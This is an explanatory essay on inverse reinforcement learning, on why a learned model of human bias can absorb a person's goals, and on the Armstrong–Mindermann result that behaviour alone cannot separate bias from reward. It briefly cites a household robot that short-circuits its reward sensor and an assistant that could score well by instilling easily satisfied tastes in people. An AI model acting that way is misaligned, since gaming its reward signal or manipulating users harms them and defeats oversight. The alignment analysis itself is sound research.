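# When a learned model of human bias absorbs the person's goals

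## What is an AI system learning when it learns a person's biases?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, which scores each situation or action, and a program searches for behaviour that earns a high total. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but badly for scrambling an egg, because nobody knows how to write down the numbers. IRL instead starts with examples of people acting and looks for a reward function that would explain them. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), who survey the field in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is at Google Maps. Engineers there fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers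 weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%.

People tend to repeat the same mistakes. A system that assumes every action reflects what the person wants will mistake those errors for goals. One remedy is to give the system a model of the person's biases so that it can correct for them. Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one option is to have the system learn that model from data as well. But a bias model flexible enough to capture any error can also capture some of the person's goals. The system can then fit the person's behaviour perfectly while treating part of what the person wants as bias.

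### Behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner

A *state* is a situation the person can be in, and an *action* is something the person can do there. *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives the example of a program that learns from a human driver. The states are the car's possible positions and orientations, and the actions are the signals to the steering wheel and brake. A *transition function* $T$ gives the probability of each next state after each action. The *reward function* $r$ gives a value to each state or action. A *policy* $\pi$ describes the driver's behaviour by giving the action the driver takes in each state, or the probability of each action.

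Something has to turn the reward into the policy, and the name for it is the *planner*. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, write the world without its rewards as $w$ and the planner as $D$, which gives

$$\text{policy} = \text{planner}(\text{world}, \text{reward}), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \pi = D(w, r).$$

The planner $D$ covers everything that turns what a person wants into what they do, including foresight, forgetfulness, false beliefs and impatience. An observer can watch the policy $\pi$ and usually knows the environment $w$, but $D$ and the reward $r$ are hidden. IRL has traditionally inferred $r$ by assuming $D$.

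The simplest assumption is that the person plans perfectly. Each action in each state then has a value

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

that is, the reward now plus the expected value of carrying on as well as possible afterwards, with $\gamma$ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A perfect planner always takes the action with the highest $Q$.

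Since one slip is enough to contradict that model, most work assumes *Boltzmann rationality* instead. People choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, according to the softmax formula:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses the better action. If one of two actions is better by one unit, a person with $\beta = 0$ takes it 50% of the time, a person with $\beta = 1$ takes it 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 3$ takes it 95% of the time.

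Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain, choices look random because they depend on temporary preferences that the observer cannot see, so every choice is optimal. An early Bayesian version of IRL treated the randomness as error. Both approaches fit the same equation to the same data, but they disagree about whether a departure from the predicted best action reflects what the person wants or a mistake. This question arose before anyone tried to learn a planner.

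*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's preferences between answers. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, find that alignment methods typically treat behaviour as a reliable proxy for preference. The Boltzmann model is an odd assumption because, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a person would have to know the exact value of every action to err in the proportions the formula requires.

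### Why random noise cannot stand for a systematic error

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it, and misses the deadline anyway. Shah and colleagues use this case to ask what an observer should conclude. The student misjudged how long the work would take, an error psychologists call the planning fallacy, and it would be silly to infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimate their own completion times, though not other people's, in a variety of academic and everyday tasks. When they predict, they think through their plan for the current task and pay little attention to how long earlier ones took.

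The softmax formula cannot represent the direction of the error. Under Boltzmann rationality, the best action is always the most probable one, so people may often miss it but can never choose a particular worse action more often than the best one. If somebody picks the worse of two options four times in five, then with $\beta = 1$ the formula reproduces this frequency only if the worse option's value is about 1.4 units higher. A different $\beta$ changes the size of that difference but never its sign. More data will not help, because each repeated mistake counts as further evidence that the person likes the result. The formula also cannot distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

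Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of this kind. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task. Working lowers her utility by one unit, finishing earns her a reward $R$ less a tiny penalty for each day of delay, and the program has to infer $R$. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, but Alice does it on the last. After she had waited six days, a program that assumed optimal choice plus softmax noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the estimate of $R$ rose back to only slightly above its starting point, so the program had learned almost nothing about what she wanted, because its model could explain the whole sequence only as largely random behavior.

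### From one assumed bias to a learned planner

A second program in the same simulation did better. It allowed that Alice might be a *hyperbolic discounter*, someone who gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. Such a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. This program never became confident that Alice was indifferent to the task. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had already developed the approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). They built false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting into a planner, and inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together from movements around a simple grid. They also found that a few observed actions often fit several different sets of preferences.

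Building a specific bias into the model of a person works when it is the right bias. If the program explains the graduate student's behaviour by hyperbolic discounting instead of the planning fallacy, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that then deletes the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. This problem is called *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumed model of the person and the process that produced the behaviour. There is some dispute about how much harm it does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that small, adversarially chosen biases can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also gives a set of assumptions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

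Accurate prediction is weak evidence that a model has identified a person's goals. In another example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person spends 99 days on dull work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull work for its own sake predicts correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of how the work leads to it may well score lower.

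Real people have many biases at once, and Shah and colleagues thought it hopeless to know exactly which one is at work in a given case, so they proposed learning $D$ instead of assuming it. They replaced the planner with a neural network and trained it to reproduce what people do. Whatever biases people have should then be learned by the network without anyone having to name them. They tried this on simulated people, with mixed results. The bias model is the part of the learned planner that describes systematic departures from optimal choice, but the training data has no labels to show which part that is.

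### Predicting a person and helping one

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the worry about this step before the experiments, in a 2015 post titled *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system would have nothing left to learn about the person's behaviour, but it would still have to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano judged that problem wide open.

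His reasoning depends on what the system is for. If the aim is to predict people or to match a human expert at a job, a more accurate model is always better, and the system needs only the policy. If the aim is to help people do better than they would on their own, a perfect model of their behaviour yields a perfect imitation of it, mistakes included. To improve on the person, the system must know which parts of the behaviour to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," he wrote. He granted that simple error models had worked so far in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also allowed that advances in cognitive science might show that the question was not well defined.

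Steinhardt and Evans illustrated the distinction with the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that worked for everybody were available. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behavior across a wide range of imagined circumstances. Most people who know something about addiction would still hesitate to say that he values it, and would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes at random moments.

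Suppose Bob smokes on 73% of the occasions when he could, and the softmax formula (with $\beta = 1$) gives the probability of each action from the sum of its value to him and any bias towards it. Under one theory, smoking is worth one unit more to him than abstaining, and he has no bias. Under the other, it is worth one unit *less*, but addiction adds a bias of two units. The sum is one unit higher for smoking in both cases, so both theories predict 73%. A tobacco company could forecast sales with either theory, but an assistant deciding whether to buy Bob cigarettes or nicotine patches has to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call each such combination of bias and values a *planner-reward pair*. They proved that for any observed policy and any reward function, some planner produces that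 policy from that reward function.

A learned bias model can go wrong in two directions. In *absorption*, the bias model includes part of what the person wants. If Bob enjoys smoking, has weighed the risks and accepts them, a system that settles on the second account has mistaken his enjoyment for an addiction. In *reverse absorption*, the system treats a real bias as something the person wants. The first account makes this mistake if Bob is an addict who would rather be free of cigarettes.

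The two errors affect the person differently. Suppose the graduate student's late nights come from the planning fallacy. An assistant that commits reverse absorption concludes that the student likes working this way, and it plans the next paper with the same late start. The student is then no better off than without help, and can be worse off if the assistant tries to provide more of what it thinks the student enjoys, as with the deleted draft. Now suppose instead that the student knew how long the paper would take, and kept revising to the last night because the quality of the argument mattered more than sleep. An assistant that commits absorption attributes the revising to a compulsion and infers that the student wants to be done as soon as the paper is passable, so it submits an early draft. The student objects, but a sufficiently flexible bias model can explain the objection, like any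 other behaviour, as another symptom of the compulsion.

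## Why can behaviour alone not tell a bias from a goal?

Carol eats lunch at a canteen that serves cake and salad. Sometimes she orders the day before, and sometimes she chooses at the counter. Cake gives her a reward of 6 while she eats it. Salad gives her a reward of 10, but only a day later, when she feels better for it. Her one bias is that she halves any reward she has to wait for, however long the wait. When she orders the day before, she has to wait for both rewards, so salad counts for 5 and cake for 3, and she orders salad. At the counter, the cake is immediate and counts for its full 6, while salad still counts for 5, so she takes the cake.

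People in experiments reverse their preferences in much this way. Skalse and Abate (2024) model such a reversal with a gym membership in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Buying the membership costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and a benefit of 30 arrives one step later. A hyperbolic discounter who divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1+t$ values the whole plan at $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, which is better than the 0 from going home. Once the person has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so going home is better. A person who does not foresee this change buys the membership and never exercises, while a person who foresees it never buys. A person resolute enough to stick to the original plan buys the membership and uses it. All three have the same reward and the same discounting, so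 even a well-understood bias does not fully determine the planner.

Suppose an observer has the complete table Christiano imagined. For Carol, it has two entries, salad when she orders ahead and cake at the counter. It does not include the 6, the 10 or the halving. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the same complete knowledge of behaviour in their proofs.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann hold the environment fixed and write the planner as $p$. Their theorem is that for any reward function $R$ and any policy $\pi$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

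The conclusion holds even if we replace the proof's absurd planner, under which Carol's wants have no influence on her lunch, with one that responds to rewards. Suppose cake is worth 9 to Carol and salad 2, whenever she orders. Suppose also that her colleagues can see the advance order sheet, and that embarrassment adds 10 to the pull of salad there. She then orders salad ahead (12 against 9) and takes cake at the counter (9 against 2), exactly as before. Her wants do matter here, because she would switch to salad at the counter too if it became much more rewarding. Any other pair of values for cake and salad can fit the same choices, given a bias of the right size in the right setting.

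*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a version of this for choices between pairs of options. In its model, the log-odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij},$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the options' values, $\beta_{ij} \ge 0$ is the attention the person pays to the difference, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default, a pull towards one option whatever its value. For any values one cares to propose, the default $\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$ reproduces the data. The default plays the part that addiction played in the second theory of Bob's smoking. The paper concludes that a larger reward model or more passive data cannot, by itself, choose between such explanations. Ruling out defaults helps a little: attention cannot be negative, so the choices then at least reveal which option the person values more.

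A Bayesian observer runs into the same difficulty. To judge how well a reward function explains the behaviour, it has to average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

Carol has four possible policies, because she could choose either dish on either occasion. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward function, and for any reward function, exactly a quarter of all planners assign it Carol's actual policy. An observer that starts out thinking every planner equally likely therefore gets $P(\pi \mid R) = 1/4$ for every $R$, so even years of watching her lunches leave its beliefs about her reward function unchanged. Any firmer conclusion must come from $P(p)$, the observer's prior opinion about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is, unless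 one adds a further premise.

The theorem also says that if a planner can produce the observed policy at all, then some reward function makes it do so. An engineer who assumes the wrong planner will usually still find a reward function that fits the behaviour, and the fit won't show that the reward function is wrong.

### Three degenerate pairs and the mirror image

Armstrong and Mindermann then construct planner-reward pairs that fit any policy. They call three of them degenerate because one half of each pair contributes almost nothing.

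The *indifferent* pair is $(p_\pi, 0)$. The planner $p_\pi$ from the proof outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward, and the reward here is zero everywhere. This is the extreme case of absorption, in which everything Carol might want has become part of the bias model.

The *greedy* pair is $(p_g, R_\pi)$. The greedy planner $p_g$ takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 for the action the person took and 0 for any other. Carol gets 1 for salad and 0 for cake when she orders ahead, and the reverse at the counter. This is the extreme case of reverse absorption, because every quirk in her behaviour is modelled as something she wants.

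In the *anti-greedy* pair, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, the reward is $-1$ for whatever the person did and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the *lowest* reward.

A more natural relative of the greedy pair treats Carol as unbiased, with tastes that differ by situation. Salad is worth 5 to her and cake 3 when she orders ahead, but at the counter cake is worth 6 and salad 5. Perhaps she enjoys having planned a healthy lunch and finds the cake more appealing when she can smell it. These are the same numbers that her impatience produced, but here they are her actual rewards, so she picks the better option every time.

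The anti-greedy pair is one case of a general construction. For any planner $p$, define its negative by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. If $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy, so does $(-p, -R)$, because

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Negating both the reward and the planner in the true account of Carol gives a reward of $-6$ for cake and $-10$ for salad, so in this version she dislikes both and dislikes salad more. The negated planner still halves the reward of anything delayed, but then picks the option with the lowest value. Ordering ahead, she compares $-3$ for cake with $-5$ for salad and chooses salad. At the counter, she compares $-6$ with $-5$ and chooses cake. The true account predicts the same choices.

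An assistant that takes over Carol's lunch orders has to act on one of these accounts. In the table, the assistant orders whatever the inferred reward function scores highest, at full weight and without her impatience. The last column shows how much she loses over two lunches, one ordered ahead and one at the counter, if the impatience account is true.

| Account of Carol | Inferred reward | Assistant's advance order | Assistant's counter order | Carol's loss |
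|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | cake 6, salad 10 | salad | salad | 0 |
| Unbiased, tastes differ by situation | ahead: cake 3, salad 5; counter: cake 6, salad 5 | salad | cake | 4 |
| Indifferent pair | 0 for everything | anything | anything | 0 to 8 |
| Greedy pair | 1 for what she did, otherwise 0 | salad | cake | 4 |
| Anti-greedy pair | −1 for what she did, otherwise 0 | cake | salad | 4 |
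| Negated impatience | cake −6, salad −10 | cake | cake | 8 |

If Carol can skip lunch for a reward of 0, the assistant that accepts the negated account cancels her meals. The impatience account is harmless only if it is true. If her tastes differ by situation, that account has absorbed one of her goals, and the assistant that accepts it takes away the cake she prefers at the counter, leaving her 1 unit worse off.

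A reward function and its negative can both be believable, even though it is hard to take seriously a person who systematically pursues what they like least. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player whose hand is so strong that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat it. Her opponent has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. In this hand the two rewards are exact negatives of each other, and the planners differ only in how she estimates her opponent's cards. One could try to settle this by watching how she plays when she knows his hand. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people who read each other in this way already rely on many assumptions.

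Beliefs like hers are part of the planner, and they are hard to recover even in much easier conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an AI system that makes no planning errors and whose objective the observer knows. The system chooses between two medical treatments and has learned exactly how each one affects patients' blood pressure and outcomes. Two different internal models match everything it has seen. Then some patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model, the average outcome (on a scale from 0 to 1) is 0.8 with the first treatment and 0.2 with the second, and under the other it is 0.4 and 0.8. The observer doesn't know which model the system has, so they cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

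Manipulation raises the same problem. Suppose the canteen puts up an effective advertisement and Carol starts ordering cake every time. The advertisement may have given her a new taste, which she now rationally satisfies, or she may want what she always wanted and the advertisement has overridden her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both accounts fit her behaviour. They propose to count an influence as overriding when it puts people in situations where they do badly by their own reward function, but this test requires already knowing the reward function that the observer was trying to find. The ambiguity matters because an assistant that gives even a small probability to the theory that new tastes count may be able to score well by giving people tastes that are very easy to satisfy.

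### How much an assistant can guarantee

*Regret* is the value a person loses, by their own true reward function, because an assistant follows one policy instead of the best one. If $V_R^\pi$ is the expected total reward under $R$ from following $\pi$, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - V_R^{\pi}.$$

An assistant that cannot rule out any reward function might at least hope to choose a policy that is tolerable under all of them. The following bound limits how well it can do:

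$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst mistake that was possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proves it for robots that receive a faulty reward signal. In the paper's example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the maximum reading. The robot does badly by staying in the shower if that reading is faulty, but it does badly by baking cakes instead if the cake reading is faulty and the shower really is that good. A person's behaviour is a similar signal, since it reflects their reward function after some unknown distortion.

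The proof pairs each reward function $R$ with its negation $-R$. Let $M$ be the highest total reward that any policy can get under $R$, and $m$ the lowest. A policy that gets a total of $V$ has a regret of $M - V$. Under $-R$ every total changes sign, so the best possible total is $-m$, the policy gets $-V$, and its regret is $V - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$ for any policy, so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more. Choosing the $R$ for which $M - m$ is largest gives the bound.

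Carol's two lunches give a total of 20 if both are salad and 12 if both are cake. An assistant that always serves salad has a regret of 0 under her true reward and 8 under the negated one. Always serving cake reverses these figures, and serving one of each gives a regret of 4 under both. If these were the only two candidate reward functions, one of each would be the safest choice, and Carol already does this when left alone. But copying her habits is not safe once the other accounts are considered, because under the anti-greedy account she is wrong on both occasions. The assistant could also toss a coin before each meal. Its average regret would then be exactly half the maximum under every possible reward function, which is the best guarantee that the bound allows. Since the coin toss requires no information about Carol, even years of records would not let an assistant improve on this guarantee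 without assumptions about her planner.

Watching her for longer while it works does not help the assistant, because $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ predict the same behaviour at every step. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) derives a related result for regret, measured as a share of the attainable value. If an agent can be in either of two places and does not know which one is rewarded, it can do no better than alternate, and it loses half the value whichever place is rewarded. The only exceptions are cases where the agent has no meaningful choice.

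The bound concerns only the worst case, so it gives no reason to think that a given assistant will do badly. Hardly anybody would think Carol as likely to hate salad as to like it. That judgement is sensible, but it doesn't come from observing her lunches. Everitt and colleagues find their own result unsurprising, because if any distortion is possible, the signal has effectively no connection to the true reward. They conclude that researchers have to state how the two are related. Their positive results all assume limited corruption, which means that the designers may have made certain situations safe and that only a limited number of the others can be corrupt.

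### Ambiguities that remain when the planner is known

IRL researchers knew long before this theorem that behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. The older ambiguities arise even when the observer knows exactly how the person plans, and most of them do much less damage.

The simplest ambiguity is rescaling. Suppose Carol chooses at the counter by the softmax formula with $\beta = 1$, so that perceived values of 6 and 5 make her take the cake 73% of the time. Values of 12 and 10 with $\beta = 0.5$ also give 73%. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) follows the usual convention of fixing the noise level at 1 and measuring rewards in those units. This loses nothing, because doubling every reward does not change which lunch is better. Adding a constant to every reward is usually harmless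 too, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that this holds only if people cannot change how long the episode lasts. A traveller who gained 5 extra units for each leg of a journey would have a reason to add legs.

A less obvious ambiguity is *potential-based shaping*. Take any function $h$ that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward $r$ with

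$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s).$$

The new reward function adds $h(s')$ when the person enters a state $s'$ and subtracts it when they leave. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that this does not change behaviour. Shaping turns each action's long-run value $Q(s,a)$ into $Q(s,a) - h(s)$. This shifts the values of all actions available in a state by the same amount, and the softmax formula depends only on the differences between them. Econometricians have also proved that shaping is the only ambiguity left if people choose by the softmax rule and the observer knows the environment and the discount factor.

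Suppose an unbiased canteen customer has $\gamma = 0.9$ and gets an immediate reward of 6 from cake and 5 from salad. Let $h$ be 10 for the state "afternoon after a salad" and 0 for all others. The shaped reward for choosing salad is $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$, and the afternoon then brings $-10$, worth $-9$ at lunchtime. The total is still 5, so the customer still prefers cake. If the canteen moves to a site where people go straight home after lunch, the state "afternoon after a salad" never occurs. The original reward function still predicts cake, by 6 to 5, but the shaped one predicts salad, by 14 to 6. Rawat and Rust make the general point that reward functions whose predictions agree perfectly in one environment can predict different behaviour in another.

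Shaping does no harm to an assistant, though, as long as the environment stays the same, because it changes the total value of every policy from a given starting point by the same amount. All the shaped versions of a reward therefore rank the policies identically. van der Laan and colleagues use this to estimate how much better one policy is than another without deciding which reward function is the true one. But Carol's impatience account and its negation rank the possible lunches in opposite orders.

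Rawat and Rust also count what an observer would need to know. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a policy supplies $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers. The unknowns are the rewards, the person's beliefs about what leads to what, and the discount factor, which by their count come to

$$1 + |S|(|A|-1) + |S|^2|A|.$$

Even before allowing for any bias, a problem with two states and two actions has 11 unknowns and 2 observed numbers. With ten states and three actions, there are 321 unknowns and 20 observed numbers.

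With so much freedom, a perfect fit is very easy to get. Rawat and Rust point to a trivial estimator that always achieves one:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The estimator scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, $\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The probabilities of the actions in a state add up to 1, so $\log \sum_a e^{\hat r(s,a)} = \log 1 = 0$. As van der Laan and colleagues note, the future is therefore worth nothing in any state, and the softmax formula returns the original probabilities. For Carol at the counter, cake gets $\log 0.73 = -0.31$ and salad gets $\log 0.27 = -1.31$. The estimator is the noisy counterpart of the greedy pair. It fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and it satisfies all the equations for optimal behaviour, so neither the fit nor the equations can reveal a mistake. If the person is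 unbiased apart from softmax noise, $\log \pi$ is a shaped version of the true reward and does no harm in a fixed environment. Applied to Carol, the estimator treats the cake she usually picks at the counter as what she wants.

Economists usually remove the shaping ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacement, whose cost the model specifies. Kang calls this a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust consider it "far from innocuous", because a wrong value still fits the behaviour perfectly and can lead to wrong predictions once the environment changes. These views are compatible, since Kang is describing what the model can express in the original environment, while Rawat and Rust are concerned with using the inferred reward in a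 different one. Experiments can also reduce the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward function up to a constant.

All of this assumes that the person plans well apart from noise. Known biases make the ambiguity more serious. Suppose an observer has been told that Carol halves delayed rewards, but sees her only at the counter. Her choice is equally consistent with the salad being worth 10 tomorrow or 5 right now. Without her bias, she would choose the salad in the first case and the cake in the second. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly all environments where every episode eventually ends, if the person's discounting between now and the next step differs from the discounting the assistant is supposed to use. For any reward function, there is then another that produces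 the same behaviour but has a different best policy. So even a correct model of the bias may not be enough to correct for it.

Carol's advance orders would settle that case only if we assume that she halves delayed rewards and that her tastes stay the same from one occasion to the next. On those assumptions, if the salad were worth 5 at once, she would also order cake the day before, by 3 to 2.5, and she does not. But her lunches confirm neither assumption, and nobody can simply look up how real people discount delayed rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science.

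When the planner is unknown, watching the person in more environments does not help either. The theorem holds however many situations a policy covers, so we can treat a hundred canteens as states of one large environment. The indifferent planner then has a longer list of fixed choices, and the negated pair fits the new choices as exactly as the old ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore class the problem as a separate kind of ambiguity, worse than those IRL researchers already knew.

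People nevertheless judge one another's biases all the time, and they often agree. Most would say that Carol gives in to temptation at the counter, and few would say that she wants to be miserable but chooses badly. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn by observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An engineer would prefer a more general solution, and the standard way around no-free-lunch theorems like this one is to favour the simplest explanation that fits.

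## Does preferring the simplest explanation solve the problem?

If every continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is equally likely, nobody can predict the next number, but someone who expects a short rule will predict 10. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the same preference for simplicity would identify the right planner-reward pair. They concluded that it would not, proving part of this and arguing informally for the rest.

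### Simplicity in bits

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A string of a million sevens has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A million random digits almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits will print them. For a planner-reward pair, $K(p,R)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner $p$ and the reward $R$.

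An observer can turn this into a prior by giving each pair a probability proportional to $2^{-K(p,R)}$. Each extra bit halves the probability, so a pair that needs ten more bits is 1,024 times less likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same calculation for theories under a prior of this kind. This prior gives the Bayesian observer of Carol's lunches the reason it lacked to prefer some planners to others.

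The complexity figures depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. One could design a language in which the right account of Carol is the single symbol 0 and every rival is very long. Any theorem about which pairs are simple therefore has to exclude languages rigged in this way.

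### Why the degenerate pairs are always simple

Armstrong and Mindermann start from six short operations. Two act on a pair, either applying the planner to the reward function to get the policy or negating both halves. Two take a policy and build either the indifferent planner or the greedy pair's reward function. The last two form a pair by attaching a zero reward to any planner, or the greedy planner to any reward function. Chains of these operations turn any pair that fits the behaviour into one of the degenerate pairs or into its own negative.

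| Steps, starting from any pair that fits | Result |
|---|---|
| Get the policy; build the planner that always outputs it; attach a zero reward | Indifferent pair |
| Get the policy; build the reward for following it; attach the greedy planner | Greedy pair |
| Do the same, then negate both halves | Anti-greedy pair |
| Negate both halves | Negative of the original pair |

None of the steps needs much code. The greedy planner, for instance, is a loop that finds the largest number in a list. A language is *c-reasonable* if no chain ever adds more than $c$ bits, so that for every pair and each of the four chains $F_i$,

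$$K(F_i(p,R)) \le K(p,R) + c.$$

The proof starts with the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour. The first three chains turn it into the three degenerate pairs, each adding at most $c$ bits, so each degenerate pair lies within $c$ bits of the minimum. If the simplest account of Carol takes 500 bits and $c$ is 20, the indifferent account of her takes at most 520. The fourth chain negates a pair. Negating twice restores the original, so a pair and its negative differ in complexity by at most $c$ bits.

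Both results assume a c-reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave how small $c$ has to be to intuition. The assumption is mild, since a language in which loops and minus signs took up a lot of space would be strange.

Penalising slow programs as well as long ones does not change much. The obvious version of the greedy pair is slow because the planner has to run the person's whole policy once for every available action. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a faster planner that can recognise the standard form from the reward function's source code and run the policy just once. The indifferent pair does not need this trick because its planner does not use the reward.

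### Is the intended account more complicated?

The *intended* pair is the one that matches human judgement about what a person wants and where they go wrong. The proofs do not establish how complex it is. It could be the simplest pair, with the degenerate pairs up to $c$ bits more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that its complexity is far above the minimum. They do not try to prove this, because a proof would need a formal definition of the intended pair, and finding one would probably solve the whole problem.

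Part of their evidence is the amount of detail such an account needs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, an effect known as anchoring. To specify the intended pair, one has to say how large this effect is for each person and each kind of good, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair also implies a figure, in every situation, for how much the person loses by their own standards, while under the indifferent and greedy pairs that figure is always zero.

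They also point out that people's judgements of rationality vary. A 1984 comparison found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people's choices break a standard axiom of decision theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If eight accounts of Carol are equally reasonable, picking one takes three more bits of information, which her behaviour does not provide. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour, and have not found one.

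### Kokotajlo's objection

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this evidence shows only that the intended pair is complicated. For the conjecture to hold, the pair must be more complicated than the simplest alternative. Perhaps the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour represents the person's goals and then plans imperfectly to achieve them. A short description of the degenerate pairs would then contain the intended pair plus a wrapper, and a search through programs from shortest to longest would find the intended pair first. This possibility is consistent with everything Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

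Kokotajlo also thought their argument proved too much, because it would apply to physics as well. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions. A degenerate theory could leave the initial conditions empty and make the law a list of everything that ever happens. Another could put the whole list in the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both theories are barely longer than the shortest description of history. The true laws are complicated, and physicists are still looking for them after centuries of work, but hardly anybody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics.

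Armstrong answered with an analogy to compressed files. A degenerate pair unpacks into one picture, the policy. The intended pair unpacks into two, the policy and a detailed map of the person's biases, so it should be the bigger file unless the second picture follows easily from the first. A standard identity, which holds up to a small error, shows exactly where the two sides part:

$$K(\pi, b) = K(\pi) + K(b \mid \pi^*).$$

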